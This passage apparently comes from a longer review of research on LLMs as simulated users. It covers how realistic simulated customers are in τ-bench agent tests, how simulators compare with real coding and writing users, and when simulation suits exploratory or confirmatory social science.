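Developers also use LLMs as simulated users to test AI agents, which complete tasks over several steps. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked this practice in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents for an airline and a retailer. An LLM normally plays the customer, who makes a request such as changing a flight. The researchers had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

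The simulators were wordier, politer and more forthcoming than people. A simulated customer might open with a full name, an email address, an order number and a date, where a person would just ask for help with a return. The figures for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, show how large the differences can be:

| Share of the customer's messages that … | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
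| are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| change strategy | 8.4% | 19.1% |

To compare a simulator's rate *M* with the human rate *H*, Zhou and colleagues calculate

100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*).

The score is 100 when the rates are equal. For short messages it is 100 × 2 × 1.0 / 30.0, or about 7. They average many such scores for behavior, then combine the result with measures of how well the simulator reproduces the agent's success rate and people's ratings. On the resulting index, separate groups of people scored 92.7 against each other, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5, only slightly closer to people than the older GPT-4o at 71.2.

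The index may score simulators too highly because it compares averages. If 29% of real customers always write short messages and the rest never do, a simulator whose customers each write short messages 29% of the time gets a perfect score on that measure.

Easy customers inflate an agent's measured success rate, which was 63.6% with people and as high as 77.8% with simulators. A developer who relied on the simulator with the highest rate would expect about 22 failures per 100 customers and get about 36 with real ones. The exact size of this effect is uncertain, because τ-bench measures success by checking the final state of a database, and people judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful.

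Simulators were also unreliable when they rated the agent afterward. On scales with three to five options, GPT-5.1's ratings were higher than people's by 1.11 points for how human-like the agent was and by 0.83 points for willingness to use it again, but slightly lower for whether it had completed the task. A developer can't correct these ratings with a single adjustment, because they are too high on some questions and too low on others.

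Zhou and colleagues tried to make a simulator more realistic by telling it how real customers behave. In their test with GPT-5 mini on 50 tasks, some behaviors became more realistic, but others became less so, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was a small first attempt, and training on a large collection of real conversations might work better. But four simulators that others had already fine-tuned for realistic behavior didn't close the gap.

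These results generalize only to a limited extent because the participants were mostly English speakers in the US and were acting out a task. Someone whose own flight has been canceled may behave differently.

### Coding and writing

Mehri and colleagues avoided the problem of role-playing by using 5,000 real chatbot conversations each for coding and writing. They extracted the user's goal from each conversation and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals. An LLM then described each user's behavior, such as how they made requests and reacted to answers, and the researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters.

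The gap was larger for writing than for coding. On coding, the best simulator's Jensen-Shannon divergence from real users was 0.246, compared with 0.028 between two groups of real users. On writing, the best general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.466, compared with 0.020 between real users. A small model trained to imitate users came closer, at 0.411, but its training data overlapped with the test. These were recent models, so the gap is not limited to older ones.

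The errors on coding tasks resemble those of the simulated customers. Gemini 3.1 Pro was good at imitating how users ask for alternatives and point out mistakes, but it rarely reproduced users who were terse, businesslike or commanding. It also invented an unusually enthusiastic user who often thanks the assistant and says hello and goodbye. An assistant trained on such users would see few blunt, incomplete requests.

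For every simulator, a simple classifier could tell real users from simulated ones at least 91% of the time. By the earlier classifier formula, this implies a total variation distance of at least 2 × 0.91 − 1 = 0.82.

Many of the simulators behaved more like each other than like people. In 30% of comparisons between two simulators, the divergence was below 0.10, less than half the smallest divergence from real users. If an assistant does well with several simulators, that may therefore only reflect the simulators' shared habits. Mixing models that behaved differently reduced the divergence from real users a little. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each coding conversation lowered it to 0.226.

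Post-training, which includes instruction tuning, may contribute to the problem here as it did in SimBench. Developers train assistants to be helpful, clear and pleasant, but many real users have none of these qualities. In a preliminary experiment on writing, a small Qwen model resembled real users more closely before post-training than after it.

### Exploring and confirming

Anthis and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers can already use simulations for pilot studies and exploration. Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico* reports that Anthis expects another year of work to bring substantial improvements and believes social science needs faster tools to keep up with changes in technology and society.

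Simulation is useful for exploration because its mistakes there usually do little harm. A researcher who simulates 20 versions of a message and tests the most promising one on people will find out if the simulation was wrong. Only the ranking matters, so overestimating every effect by the same factor doesn't affect the choice. If simulated and real effects are normally distributed with correlation *r*, the version that looks best in simulation out of 20 will on average be 1.87*r* standard deviations better than a typical one. This is about 1.6 standard deviations with *r* = 0.85, and 0.9 even with *r* = 0.5.

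The 0.85 correlation, however, comes from effects in 70 different studies, so it may partly reflect that some topics have larger effects than others. Someone choosing between messages needs the correlation across different messages on the same topic. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested this more directly with 15 megastudies, large experiments that typically compare many interventions on the same outcome. These contained 606 effects, and the correlations were lower than in the main archive but similar to those of pooled expert forecasts. Simulation thus seems about as useful for this purpose as asking a group of experts, and it is much faster.

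Errors in exploration can still go unnoticed, because researchers don't run human tests of ideas that score poorly in simulation. If a simulator consistently scores a certain kind of message too low, researchers will stop trying that kind. They would discover the error by including a few randomly chosen rejected ideas in the human experiment.

Using simulations to confirm a new fact about people is harder, because no later human study will catch a mistake. Hullman and colleagues reject uncorrected simulations for this purpose because a match with human results in one setting may not carry over to another. Suppose a simulator is right about 90% of effects that fit earlier research and 30% of those that contradict it. If 90% of the effects in a test fit earlier research, the simulator scores 84%. But it would be right only 30% of the time about hypotheses that contradict earlier research, which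 are often the ones that most need confirmation.

Some critics would keep LLMs in confirmatory work but change their role. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* calls replacing human participants unreliable and mainly studies ways to use model predictions that don't substitute for human data. The statistical corrections described earlier do this, but they require a human sample for every study.

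Researchers need human answers to check or correct a simulation, which rules out some of the most ambitious proposals. Hullman and colleagues describe suggestions to simulate people from the past, or to rerun experiments such as the Stanford Prison Experiment with greater ethical risks than anyone could impose on real participants. Researchers can't collect the human answers they would need in either case.
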